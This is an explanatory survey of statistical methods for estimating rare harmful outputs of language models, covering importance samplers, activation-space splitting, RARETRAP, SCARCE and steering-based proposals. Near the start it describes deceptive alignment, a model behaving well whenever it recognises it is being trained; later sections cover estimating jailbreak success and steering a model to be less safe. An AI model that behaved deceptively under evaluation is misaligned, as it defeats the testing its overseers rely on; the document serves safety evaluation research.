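The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability 10^(−18), and direct sampling would take about 10^18 runs to find one such case. A tester who knew about this structure could estimate each condition's probability with a few million runs and multiply the three estimates.

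Wu and Hilton describe a case where the probability of an output is easy to estimate, even though nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces it. The model in their example outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. These hashes behave as if they were random, so the probability of any particular one is about 2^(−256).

The Center is especially concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a harmful model behaves well whenever it recognises that it is being trained. Such a model would presumably misjudge its situation occasionally. If that happened once in a trillion inputs, a red team would almost certainly miss it. The probability of a catastrophic action would still be far higher than for a harmless model, which is very unlikely to take such a complicated action by accident. Even a rough estimate of that probability could therefore distinguish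 the two models.

Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated failure probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause failures and train the model on them. Training with an estimation method that needs no failing inputs could reduce failures that nobody has found.

One objection is that accurate estimation is computationally infeasible in general. A model might misbehave only when its prompt contains the solution to a particular logic puzzle, and finding out whether a solution exists may take too long. The Center replies that an estimator doesn't have to work for every conceivable model. It hopes that an estimate can use the same information that training used to produce the model, which would be enough to detect deliberate misbehaviour. Even if this works, it doesn't solve the problem of choosing the input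 distribution. If a deceptive model waits for an event that the testers can't imitate, their distribution may give the dangerous input zero probability.

### A test with known answers

Wu and Hilton tested this idea on three small transformer language models with one, two and four layers, trained on web pages and Python code. They counted it as a failure when the model's top choice for the next token was a particular target token.

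The prompts came from eight distributions, each with 21 to 34 tokens drawn independently. The distributions included hexadecimal strings, English words in random order, Spanish text fragments, pieces of code beginning with "if", and capital letters after "He screamed:". In another distribution, prompts followed the pattern "A for American R for Return" and ended with a letter for the model to match with a word.

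For each model and distribution, the researchers ran 2^32 prompts (about 4.3 billion) to measure the true token probabilities. They usually picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5). Each estimation method could run the model about 2^16 (65,536) times. In that many runs, direct sampling would produce even the most common of these targets only 0.66 times on average. The measured probabilities are also rough for the rarest targets, since a token with a probability of 10^(−9) appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative error of 48%.

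### Two samplers guided by gradients

Two of the four methods use importance sampling with gradients. From the gradient of the target's logit, the tester can estimate roughly how much that logit would rise if the token at a given position were replaced. One calculation gives this estimate for every possible replacement, so the tester doesn't have to run the model on each of them.

The simpler sampler chooses the token at each position independently. At position i, it draws token v with probability

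qᵢ(v) ∝ pᵢ(v) exp(sᵢ(v)/T)

Here pᵢ(v) is the token's original probability, sᵢ(v) is its average predicted effect on the target's logit, and T controls how strongly the sampler favours tokens with larger predicted effects. At T = 1, a predicted effect of 3 multiplies a token's probability by about 20 relative to a token with no predicted effect. The average effects depend on which prompts the sampler draws, so it updates them after each of 256 batches.

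This sampler can't represent a failure that depends on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being identical. The other sampler can, because its proposal distribution depends on the target's logit for the whole prompt, M(x):

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(M(x)/T)

It draws from this distribution with a Markov chain that changes one token at a time, using the gradient to propose promising replacements. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

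### Two ways to extrapolate from ordinary runs

The other two methods can give an estimate even when no sample outputs the target token. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the target's logit minus the highest logit. If this difference averaged −12 with a standard deviation of 2, it would have to be six standard deviations above its mean for the target to have the highest logit, which has a probability of about one in a billion. Wu and Hilton also adjust the formula with constants fitted to the known probabilities.

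Quadratic logit decomposition uses the 512 activations from which the model computes its logits. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random prompts and record these activations.
2. Transform them so that every coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and no two coordinates are correlated. Statisticians call this whitening.
3. Choose a direction, and split each list of activations into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
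4. Combine every a with every b, which gives n² synthetic activations, and report the share for which the target token wins.

With 65,536 runs, this gives 4.3 billion combinations. For each b, the values of a that produce the target token form a single interval, so the algorithm doesn't have to check the combinations one by one. It can also reuse the same runs for every target token.

Recombining helps when a failure requires two uncommon values at once. For example, suppose a and b are independent standard normal numbers and the model outputs the target when their sum exceeds 8.49. The probability of this failure is about one in a billion. In a typical failure both numbers are near 4.24, which each exceeds about once in 90,000 draws. A sample of 65,536 runs may well contain a high a and a high b, but the two will almost never occur in the same run. Pairing every a with every b produces about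 four failing combinations on average. Recombining would not help if failure depended on a alone, because it creates no new values of a.

The estimate is biased if a and b are dependent, and whitening makes them uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more runs than the budget allowed, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of the importance samplers. Extra runs would have fixed a shortage of data, so the independence assumption was limiting the method's accuracy.

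### Scoring an estimate of a rare probability

Squared error has the same weakness as absolute error for rare failures, because an estimate of zero scores almost perfectly. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends on the ratio of the true probability P to the estimate Q:

loss = P/Q − ln(P/Q) − 1

For a true probability of 10^(−7), it gives these scores:

| Estimate | Loss |
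|---|---|
| 10^(−5) | 3.6 |
| 10^(−6) | 1.4 |
| 10^(−7) | 0 |
| 10^(−8) | 6.7 |
| 10^(−9) | 94 |
| 0 | Infinite |

An underestimate adds much more to the loss than an overestimate by the same factor, and a single estimate of zero makes a method's average loss infinite. Because the importance samplers often return zero, Wu and Hilton replaced every estimate x with ax^c + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss, using the true probabilities of the other target tokens. This turns a zero into b, so if b were 10^(−8), the zero in the table would have a loss of 6.7. Someone testing a real model wouldn't know the true probabilities, so they couldn't make this adjustment.

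These are the average losses over the eight distributions after the adjustment. The first row, which represents direct sampling, uses the best single number for all targets.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal fit to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent-token sampler | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
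| Markov chain sampler | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Even the best of these methods was not very accurate. Its loss of 1.48 is equivalent to an estimate 11 times too high or 3.8 times too low. The independent-token sampler got worse as the models grew, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. The decomposition also got worse, which makes it less promising for models with dozens of layers.

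The averages don't show how much the results differed between distributions. On the four-layer model, the Markov chain sampler had a loss of 0.55 for the letter-matching prompts, compared with 2.30 for the independent-token sampler. For Spanish text, the Markov chain sampler did worse than both the independent-token sampler and the decomposition.

The decomposition's score probably also understates its accuracy. Parulekar and Liu, who reused these models and reference probabilities in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found an error in its public code. Correcting it made the estimates more accurate.

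### A design point in activation space

The decomposition works best when a and b contribute equally to the failure. This is hard to arrange because a has one dimension and b has 511, so the chosen direction must be unusually important. After trying several options, Wu and Hilton used the direction of the shortest whitened vector for which the model outputs the target token. This vector is the activation-space equivalent of the design point in FORM, which is the failing point nearest the origin.

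For a single target token, this version of the problem is easier than the one engineers face. The target ranks first if its logit exceeds each of the other 48,261 logits, and each comparison has a flat boundary in activation space. The failure region is therefore convex, meaning that a straight line between two failing points stays inside it. A convex region has only one nearest point, so FORM can't miss design points here as it did on the four-branch function, where it found one of four. It could miss some if any of several tokens counted as a failure, because each token has its own region.

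FORM would next estimate the failure probability as Φ(−β), where β is the length of the shortest vector. If whitened activations were normally distributed, this would be an upper bound, since the whole convex region lies beyond the flat surface through the design point. But whitening doesn't make activations normal, whereas FORM's own transformation makes an engineer's inputs normal. This can change tail probabilities enormously. A standard normal variable exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws, while one with the heavier-tailed distribution that Parulekar and Liu use for activations exceeds 6 about once in 1,100.

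The decomposition counts combinations of recorded activations instead of using Φ(−β). In this respect it is closer to line sampling, an engineering method that starts from random points and searches for the failure boundary along lines parallel to the design point's direction. Engineers can run the system at a design point to confirm that it fails, but a design point in activation space is a list of 512 numbers, and there may be no prompt that produces it.

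### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu tried to avoid the decomposition's bias by applying multilevel splitting to activations. Their score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target has the highest logit when the score reaches zero. The algorithm starts with 2,000 lists of activations from real prompts. At each level it keeps the 40% with the highest scores, copies them to get back to 2,000, and moves each copy through 900 Markov chain steps that can't lower its score below the current threshold. Reaching a probability of 10^(−9) takes about 23 levels.

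Whether the Markov chain accepts a move depends on how likely each list of activations is. The true distribution of activations is unknown, so Parulekar and Liu approximate it. They treat the whitened coordinates as independent and give each a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. The gradient of this fitted distribution steers the moves towards typical activations, while the rising thresholds push them towards the target.

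AK-MCS draws its candidates from the real input distribution and approximates the performance function. Here the algorithm computes the logits from the activations, so the performance function is exact, but the distribution is approximate. Running the chains for longer can't correct the error from approximating the distribution.

The choice of distribution had a large effect on hexadecimal strings, the hardest case. The researchers tested 12 target tokens on the two-layer model and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. There were 0 with three degrees of freedom, 1 with five, 6 with ten, and 11 with a normal distribution. The choice made little difference for the two other kinds of prompt they checked. The Markov chains seemed to work well, so the fitted distribution was the more likely cause of the worst errors.

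The method is also slow, taking 300 to 400 times as long per target token as the decomposition. On the two-layer model, the computation for one token would be enough for more than seven million ordinary runs, from which direct sampling could estimate the probabilities of the most common targets fairly well. The method should compare better on larger models, because the Markov chain only recomputes the model's final step.

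### When underestimates cost more

To score estimates of zero without adjusting them first, Parulekar and Liu use a family of losses:

loss = ∫ (t − P)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = P to t = Q

They also rescale the result so that the more common targets don't dominate the average. The small number ε keeps the loss finite when Q is zero, and α controls how much more an underestimate costs than an overestimate. If ε is negligible, α = 1.5 penalises both equally when they are wrong by the same factor, and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. These are the average losses:

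| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | α = 1.5, 2 layers | α = 1.5, 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | α = 2, 2 layers | α = 2, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| Decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,020 | 857 |
| Independent-token sampler | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Markov chain sampler | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

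Splitting does best when overestimates and underestimates are penalised equally, although its lead on the two-layer model is negligible. When underestimates are penalised more, the decomposition does best on all three models. Its estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Estimates from splitting are centred closer to the true probabilities but vary more.

Which method ranks higher can depend on α. As a simplified example, suppose one method's estimates are always 30 times too high, while another's are 10 times too high half the time and 10 times too low the other half. The second method is better at α = 1.5, with a loss of 3.0 compared with 7.3, but the first is better at α = 2, with a loss of 2.4 compared with 4.1.

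The decomposition overestimates because its independence assumption is wrong, and the same assumption could also make it underestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model may well prefer a method that overestimates, but can't count on this one always doing so. For hexadecimal strings on the two-layer model, the decomposition's loss at α = 2 was about 14,600, which is only possible if some estimates were far too low.

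The importance samplers ranked first in Wu and Hilton's comparison but rank last in this one because of their zero estimates. At α = 2, an estimate of zero for a target with a probability of 10^(−7) gives a loss of about 300,000, and making ε ten times larger would reduce that to about 30,000. The exact size of the samplers' losses therefore means little, but the losses do show how much the earlier ranking relied on using known answers to adjust the estimates.

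Splitting had its clearest advantage on the rarest tokens. On the two-layer model with α = 1.5, its loss was 18 for targets that appeared 5 to 19 times in the 4.3 billion reference runs, compared with 108 for the decomposition. For targets that appeared at least 2,000 times, the decomposition was better, with a loss of 15 compared with 89 for splitting.

All these experiments define failure as a single token. Wu and Hilton suggest that a judge model could reduce more complicated failures to one token, for example by outputting YES if some code contains a bug. This would make the gradient methods harder to use, because the judge receives the target model's reply as text. A small change to the prompt either leaves a greedy reply unchanged or abruptly changes a token, so there is no useful gradient from the judge's answer back to the prompt. The activation methods would still work in principle,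 but each run would require a complete reply.

### Estimates from the weights alone

The Center has since turned to simpler networks and a more precise goal. *Competing with sampling* proposes the "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that for every network, some explanation of its structure lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as direct sampling does with the same amount of computation. The algorithm must deduce its estimate from that structure instead of generalising from a sample of runs.

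*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of one kind of network. The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate between taking weighted sums of their activations and applying a simple nonlinear function to each sum. They have random weights and receive standard normal inputs. The method starts with the means and covariances of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. It also tracks higher-order cumulants, which are statistics that measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. It calculates the effect of the weighted sums on these statistics exactly, but has to approximate the effect of the nonlinear functions.

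In a test on rare events, the method estimated the probability that a value in the last hidden layer exceeded 3, in networks with four hidden layers of 256 activations each. It used about as much computation as 5,695 direct samples. For probabilities of around two in a million, its error was below 30%, whereas direct sampling would nearly always have returned zero. It remained better than all the alternatives down to probabilities of about two in 100 million.

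Its accuracy falls as networks get deeper. In networks with two hidden layers, its squared error in estimating ordinary averages was about 1,000 times smaller than that of direct sampling. With four layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller, and with eight, the most detailed version did worse than direct sampling.

Training creates a further problem because it can produce relationships between layers that random weights almost never have. In an extreme example from the Alignment Research Center, a network's first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and its second layer computes the same function again and checks that the two answers agree. The answers always agree, so the network always outputs 1. A method that summarises one layer at a time would treat them as independent coin flips and estimate an average output of 0.5.

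The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step would be an algorithm that updates the explanation of a network every time training changes its weights, which the Center expects to be much harder. The Center's *AlgZoo*, which presents a collection of very small trained networks, says that matching direct sampling on one with 432 parameters would be a major research breakthrough. By comparison, the smallest language model in Wu and Hilton's experiment has about 25 million parameters in its final step alone.

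## Does subset simulation work on language models?

Outside testers usually can't see a model's activations, so they need methods that work from prompts and replies alone. Subset simulation, which reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events, can work this way without a surrogate. But the tester needs a way to change a prompt slightly while preserving the input distribution, and a score that shows which prompts come closer to causing a failure.

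Two methods from 2026 try to meet these requirements. RARETRAP, from Eshra and colleagues, makes prompts from random numbers and deals with failures with an obvious measure of severity. SCARCE, from Wang and colleagues, learns a score from examples of earlier failures.

### Making prompts from random numbers

RARETRAP starts with a vector z of 200 independent standard normal numbers and turns it into a prompt of 40 tokens. For each position i in the prompt, it computes a point in the embedding space of the mapping model:

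eᵢ = m + C^(1/2) Q Rᵢ z

Here m and C are the mean and covariance matrix of the mapping model's token embeddings, so the points tend to spread out in the same directions as real tokens. The matrix Q places the 200 numbers in the larger embedding space, and Rᵢ rotates them differently for each position. The researchers draw Q and the Rᵢ at random once and keep them fixed. Position i gets the token whose embedding is nearest to eᵢ.

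The same z always produces the same prompt, so the input distribution is fully specified. Changing z moves all 40 points, and some end up nearest to a different token, so a Markov chain can move between prompts by changing z. The splitting method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* changes activations instead of z, and may reach activations that no prompt produces.

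Eshra and colleagues study two kinds of failure. The first is a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. The second is a reply that repeats itself, with the score

repetition = 1 − D₂D₃D₄

where Dₙ is the number of different n-token sequences in the reply divided by the total number of n-token sequences. A reply fails if its score is at least 0.99.

The method first tries 200 prompts. If at least 20 of them cause a failure, it reports that share and stops. Otherwise it extends the set to 1,000 prompts and begins raising the threshold, which takes 900 new runs per level. For the open model Qwen3-14B, with prompts mapped through the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, it went as follows:

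1. Among the first 1,000 replies, the longest 10% had at least 330 tokens.
2. Markov chains started from those 100 prompts produced a second set of 1,000, in which the longest 10% of replies had at least 562 tokens.
3. In the third set, 394 of the 1,000 replies reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.394, or 0.0039, and took 2,800 runs.

The threshold jumped from 562 tokens to 20,000 in one level because these replies tend to either stop fairly soon or, as Eshra and colleagues found, continue to whatever limit is set. Length was still a useful score, since prompts that produced moderately long replies were far more likely to produce replies of 20,000 tokens. About 0.4% of the original prompts did so, compared with 39% of the third set.

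### Estimates for open and commercial models

The researchers tested ten open models, eight of them with two versions of the mapping. One version used the target model's own embeddings and the other used those of Qwen3-0.6B. These are some of the estimated probabilities of a 20,000-token reply:

| Target model | With its own embeddings | Runs | With Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
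| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.00 | 200 | 1.00 | 200 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.55 | 200 | 0.0093 | 2,800 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 200 | 0.018 | 1,900 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.019 | 1,900 | 0.090 | 1,900 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.0039 | 2,800 | 0.016 | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 2,800 | 0.0039 | 2,800 |

Most of these failures are not rare. Of the 40 probabilities estimated for the open models across both kinds of failure, 16 were at least 0.1, so the first 200 prompts were enough to estimate them. Only two of the 40 were below 0.001.

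RARETRAP also works on commercial models, because it needs only their replies. The researchers tested two, with prompts mapped through Qwen3-0.6B:

| Target model and reasoning setting | Length that counts as a failure | Estimated probability | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 tokens | 0.00023 | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 tokens | 0.00034 | 3,700 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 tokens | 0.013 | 1,900 |

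These models sampled their replies at random, so their estimates include chance in the replies as well as in the prompts. The open models used greedy decoding. The figures for Claude also depend on its provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the original prompts. By the fourth level the blocked share had fallen to about 30%, because the chains had moved towards prompts that passed the filter. GPT-5.4's estimate is 39 times Claude's at the same length. If the filter had blocked prompts regardless of how Claude would have answered them, it would account for a factor of about 3.7 of the 39.

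The lowest estimated failure probability was 0.00023. If all the inputs within each level were independent, subset simulation would estimate this probability with a relative error of about 17% using 3,700 runs. Direct sampling would need roughly 140,000 runs for the same error. For GPT-5.4, where failures were more common, direct sampling would need only about 2.5 times as many runs as subset simulation, by the same calculation.

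The real errors are larger because the chains repeat prompts. When the model's reply to a new prompt falls short of the current threshold, the chain keeps its old prompt and counts it again. Eshra and colleagues adjust the step size to aim for an acceptance rate of 30%. At that rate, a chain of ten prompts contains fewer than four different ones on average.

### How much the mapping matters

Changing the mapping model changed the estimate for Nemotron-Nano by a factor of 59. Eshra and colleagues say such changes can shift estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Neither mapping consistently gave the higher estimate, so a tester couldn't correct for the choice by multiplying by a constant.

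This is not an error in the sampling, since each mapping model defines its own distribution of prompts. The researchers suggest comparing target models under one fixed mapping, but the comparison can also depend on which mapping is used. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning was about 1.2 times as likely as Qwen3.8-27B to give a repetitive reply when prompts were mapped through Qwen3-0.6B, and seven times as likely when they were mapped through Qwen2.5-0.5B.

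The results also depend on the details of the mapping. For Qwen3-14B, with Qwen3-0.6B as the mapping model, the probability of a 20,000-token reply fell from 0.010 for 20-token prompts to 0.0039 for 40-token prompts and 0.00086 for 80-token prompts. In another test, the researchers kept each target's own embeddings but replaced the mapping's matrices with a simpler random projection. More than half of Qwen3.5-9B's replies had reached the limit under the original mapping, but under the simpler one its median reply was 2,369 tokens long.

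None of these distributions resembles ordinary use. The prompts are short strings of characters from several scripts, with no clear request. In one reply, a DeepSeek model wrote that it was confused and should stop, then continued for about 18,000 more tokens. Qwen3.5-9B drafted a sensible request for clarification and labelled it final, but kept revising it until it reached the limit. In nearly every GPT-5.4 run that hit the limit, hidden reasoning used all the tokens, so the user would have seen no answer.

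Such failures waste computation, and an attacker could use them to overload a service, but they aren't catastrophic. They also suit subset simulation unusually well, because the tokens in a reply are easy to count. The experiments show that the algorithm can work on a chatbot when the tester has a good way to score replies, but not whether dangerous behaviour can be scored that well.

### Checks on the estimates

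Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four cases, two for each kind of failure, and ran RARETRAP five times in each. The average of the five estimates fell inside direct sampling's 95% confidence interval in all four cases, as did most of the individual estimates. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons covered. The lowest estimate in the whole study is about one in 4,300, so the study provides no evidence about failures that occur once in a million prompts.

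Some of the researchers' other results suggest that single estimates can be off by more than the ideal formulas imply. When they raised the limit for Qwen3-14B from 20,000 to 32,768 tokens, the estimated failure probability rose from 0.0039 to 0.0076. For Nemotron-Nano, it rose from 0.0093 to 0.015 when the limit went from 20,000 to 100,000. Under the same prompt distribution, replies can't exceed a higher limit more often than a lower one, so the increases must come from sampling error, or from new random matrices if the researchers redrew the mapping. With independent inputs, the error for Qwen3-14B would have been only about 14%.

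Another problem is ties, which occur when different vectors produce the same prompt or different prompts produce replies of the same length. In one test with 100 random numbers instead of 200, the first two thresholds for Qwen3-14B were both 275 tokens, so more than 90% of the replies in the second set must have had exactly 275 tokens. Because the threshold didn't rise, the second level's true conditional probability was 1, but the formula would still have multiplied the estimate by 0.1. The run reached the target length after six levels, and the researchers reported no probability for it. They acknowledge that ties can bias the results and that their method doesn't yet correct for them.

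### Finding a score for harmful behaviour

Many dangerous actions have no equivalent of a token count. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes important data through a combination of tool calls. The outcome is yes or no, so it can't guide subset simulation towards the first failure.

The ideal score would be the probability that the failure eventually happens, given what the model has written so far. Before the first token, this score equals the probability that the tester wants to estimate. Computing the score exactly would mean adding up every possible continuation, about 10^47 of them for ten tokens of output from the small model GPT-2. A tester could instead train another model to predict the score, but Yang and colleagues point out that this is also a rare-event problem, because ordinary runs provide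 so few examples of the failure.

Even a graded score may be a poor guide. Liu and colleagues tested this with a method related to multilevel splitting. At regular intervals, it sorts partly written replies to a fixed prompt into groups and generates extra continuations for the rare groups, with lower weights to compensate. They applied it to a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts.

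When the researchers grouped the partial stories by toxicity score alone, the method was 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling. An opening that will lead to a toxic story often doesn't look toxic yet. Grouping the early text by the model's activations and switching to the toxicity score later made the method about twice as efficient as direct sampling. With this change, its average estimate was within 5% of a reference value from about a million direct samples. But those samples contained only about 13 toxic stories, so the reference has a relative error of about 28%.

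### Learning the score from known failures

SCARCE avoids the shortage of examples of failures by collecting them where failures are common. It uses a neural network to represent each labelled example, whether a failure or a normal case, as a list of numbers. A geometric rule then scores new cases by how close they are to the known failures. One such rule measures how far a case lies along the line from the average normal example to the average failure. Subset simulation uses this score in place of a performance function.

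The score doesn't separate failures from normal cases perfectly, so SCARCE estimates the probability of a proxy event and corrects it afterwards. The proxy event A happens when the score is at least some threshold, and T is the true failure. By Bayes' rule,

P(T) = P(A) × P(T given A) / P(A given T)

The correction is the precision (the share of cases above the threshold that are failures) divided by the recall (the share of failures that score above the threshold). If the precision is 0.9 and the recall is 0.25, the correction is 3.6, and a proxy probability of 0.00002 becomes a failure probability of 0.000072.

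The formula is exact only if precision and recall are measured on the distribution for which the tester wants the estimate. Recall is especially hard to measure because it depends on failures that nobody has collected. If half of real failures are of a new kind that scores low, the true recall is half the measured value, and the estimate is half what it should be.

### Results on digits

Wang and colleagues first tested SCARCE, without the correction, on a classifier of handwritten digits. A failure was a random change to an image that made the classifier mislabel it. Testing a million random changes to each of 100 images gave an average failure probability of 0.0040. With each of its five best scoring rules, SCARCE gave an average within 0.3% of this value, while an older version of subset simulation gave 0.0096. SCARCE's mean absolute error was 400 to 500 times smaller than the older version's.

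That comparison makes SCARCE look better than it is, because the older version was badly tuned. Wang and colleagues found that the older version's failure threshold was too loose, which made it stop early and count too many failures. SCARCE also saved little computation, using about 660,000 to 715,000 runs per image compared with a million for direct sampling. For a probability of 0.004, direct sampling with 667,000 runs would have a relative error of about 2%. The experiment is good evidence that a learned score can give the right answer, but the failures were common enough to measure by direct sampling.

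### Results on bypassed safeguards

The second test concerned attempts to bypass the safeguards of Llama-3.1-8B. The data covered 2,016 tasks (988 harmful and 1,028 harmless), with 20 exchanges per task. The score came from the activations of the judge, Llama-Guard, after it had processed the finished reply.

With the best scoring rule, the estimates differed from the reference values by an average of 2.6%. The reference values came from the same collection of conversations, and their 95% intervals extended an average of 27.9% on either side, so the estimates and references could both be wrong by a quarter or more despite agreeing closely. Wang and colleagues say the 2.6% shows agreement within the references' uncertainty, not recovery of an exact true value.

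Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of rule. The rule that had done best on digits gave an average error of about 4,000%, while another of the top five from that test gave 57%. The researchers propose choosing a rule without reference values, by measuring how rarely normal cases get scores typical of failures. Across six families of rules, the ranking by this measure had a correlation of 0.83 with the ranking by accuracy. With only six families, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from 0 to 1, so the proposal needs more testing.

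Reusing the correction for a different style of attack caused larger errors. This table compares the estimates from the best rule with the values they should have matched, where η is the share of inputs that come from attackers:

| η | Samples per level | Value to match | With the old correction | With a new correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.000076 | 0.000044 | 0.000078 |
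| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.0000076 | 0.0000062 | 0.000011 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200,000 | 0.0000076 | 0.0000045 | 0.0000081 |

The old correction made all three estimates too low, by about 42% in the first row, and using ten times as many samples didn't help. A new correction mostly solved the problem, but it required labelled examples of the new attacks, which a developer wouldn't have for an attack nobody has discovered yet.

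### Where the rarity comes from

The probabilities in the table are small mainly because the researchers chose a small η. The attacks succeeded often, at rates of 5% to 25% in the main experiment and 7.6% with the second style. SCARCE's formula treats failures on ordinary inputs as negligible, so it multiplies η by the success rate of attacks. With η = 0.001, this gives values between 0.00005 and 0.00025. Wang and colleagues note that direct sampling from such a mixture of users would take one million to ten million runs for a 10% error. But a tester who uses this formula has no reason to sample from the mixture. If attacks succeed 10% of the time, 900 attack conversations are enough to estimate that rate with a relative error of 10%, and multiplying by a known η leaves the relative error unchanged. If the tester set η to one in a billion, the same 900 conversations would yield an estimate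 of one in ten billion without providing any evidence about rare behaviour.

The simulation probably didn't run the target model. Wang and colleagues report computing times of about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, far too short to generate and judge thousands of new replies, so the simulation must have used activations from conversations they had already recorded. It therefore couldn't reveal anything about Llama-3.1-8B that wasn't in those records, and the tester could have calculated the success rate directly from them.

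A small η even makes the method less reliable, because ordinary inputs start to dominate the proxy event. The researchers show that the resulting relative error is

(1 − η)/η × (share of ordinary inputs above the threshold)/(share of attacks above the threshold)

Suppose 2% of attacks and 0.002% of ordinary inputs score above the threshold. With η = 0.001, ordinary inputs account for about half of all crossings, and the estimate is twice as high as it should be. To keep this error below 10%, an ordinary input must be less than one ten-thousandth as likely to cross the threshold as an attack. The data included only 1,028 harmless tasks. Even if none of them had crossed, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.3% on their crossing rate, far too high to confirm that the condition holds.

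### A guarantee against the less dangerous error

SCARCE comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let P̂ be the estimate after any number of levels and P the true probability of the event that the method has reached. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P̂ ≤ P/δ

The proof assumes that each level's estimated factor is, on average, no higher than the true one. The ratio P̂/P then has an average of at most 1, and Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a sequence of estimates, bounds the probability that the ratio ever becomes large. The tester can therefore stop at any level without invalidating the guarantee.

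With 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times too high. This gives a lower bound on the true probability, P ≥ δP̂, with δ = 0.05. If the estimate is 0.0001, the true value is probably at least 0.000005, but the guarantee doesn't rule out 0.01 or even 0.5. A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs an upper bound, which would limit how far the estimate can fall below the true value. The paper's appendix nevertheless describes the reported probability as a "statistically valid upper bound".

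An algorithm that always returned zero would satisfy the guarantee. Ordinary subset simulation would come very close to satisfying it on the earlier problem with two unequal failure regions, where most estimates were far too low but the average was about right. The proof's assumption has the same weakness, because it requires the estimated factors to be too low or exactly right on average. Underestimating is the less cautious direction for a safety estimate, although Wang and colleagues call the assumption conservative.

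The guarantee also assumes that the correction for precision and recall is accurate. In the test with a new style of attack, that correction caused nearly all the error, and the guarantee would have applied equally to the estimate that was 42% too low.

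## How likely is a harmful answer to a given prompt, and across a deployment?

RARETRAP and SCARCE look for prompts that cause failures. A tester can instead keep the prompt x fixed and estimate h(x), the chance that an answer sampled from the target model is harmful. This removes a major obstacle, because nobody can calculate the probability that a user will send a particular prompt, but the exact probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities the model computes for its tokens. The tester can therefore use a second language model as the proposal distribution and calculate the importance weights exactly, without a surrogate for the failure boundary.

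Angell and colleagues found with their 313 harmful requests that a model that gives safe greedy answers can still give harmful ones when sampled. Repeated sampling can also change which of two models looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B did equally well under greedy decoding, and Llama did better with fewer than about 1,000 answers per request. But after 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. These counts took more than three million answers per model, so the researchers looked for a way to estimate h(x) with less computation.

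### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

To make the less safe version that serves as their proposal distribution, the researchers shift the target model's activations so that harmful answers become common. Each harmful answer then has the weight

w = product over tokens of (probability under the original) / (probability under the proposal)

Because the weight is a product over every token, small differences compound. Suppose the less safe version makes each token of a 200-token harmful answer 5% more likely on average. That answer's weight is 1.05^(−200), or about 0.00006. Another answer of the same length with an average of 4% would have about seven times the weight. A few answers can therefore account for most of the estimate.

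Angell and colleagues use three settings to limit this. The first controls how strongly they shift the activations. The second controls how much of the original model's probabilities they mix into each token's distribution. The third controls how many tokens they generate before switching to the original model, after which every ratio is exactly 1. If they switch after ten tokens and mix the original and shifted models' probabilities equally, no ratio can exceed 2 and no weight can exceed 2^10, or 1,024.

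They choose the settings with the cross-entropy method, as in the tests on simulated driving and arithmetic. The researchers sample answers under randomly chosen settings and then pick the settings φ that maximise

average of w(y) I(y) log q_φ(y)

Here I(y) is 1 if answer y is harmful and 0 otherwise, and q_φ(y) is the probability of y under settings φ. The score is high when the proposal favours the harmful answers that the original model is most likely to give. The researchers can score the same answers under every combination of settings, so they don't need new samples for each combination. They tuned the settings on 10% of the requests and used a single proposal for all the requests.

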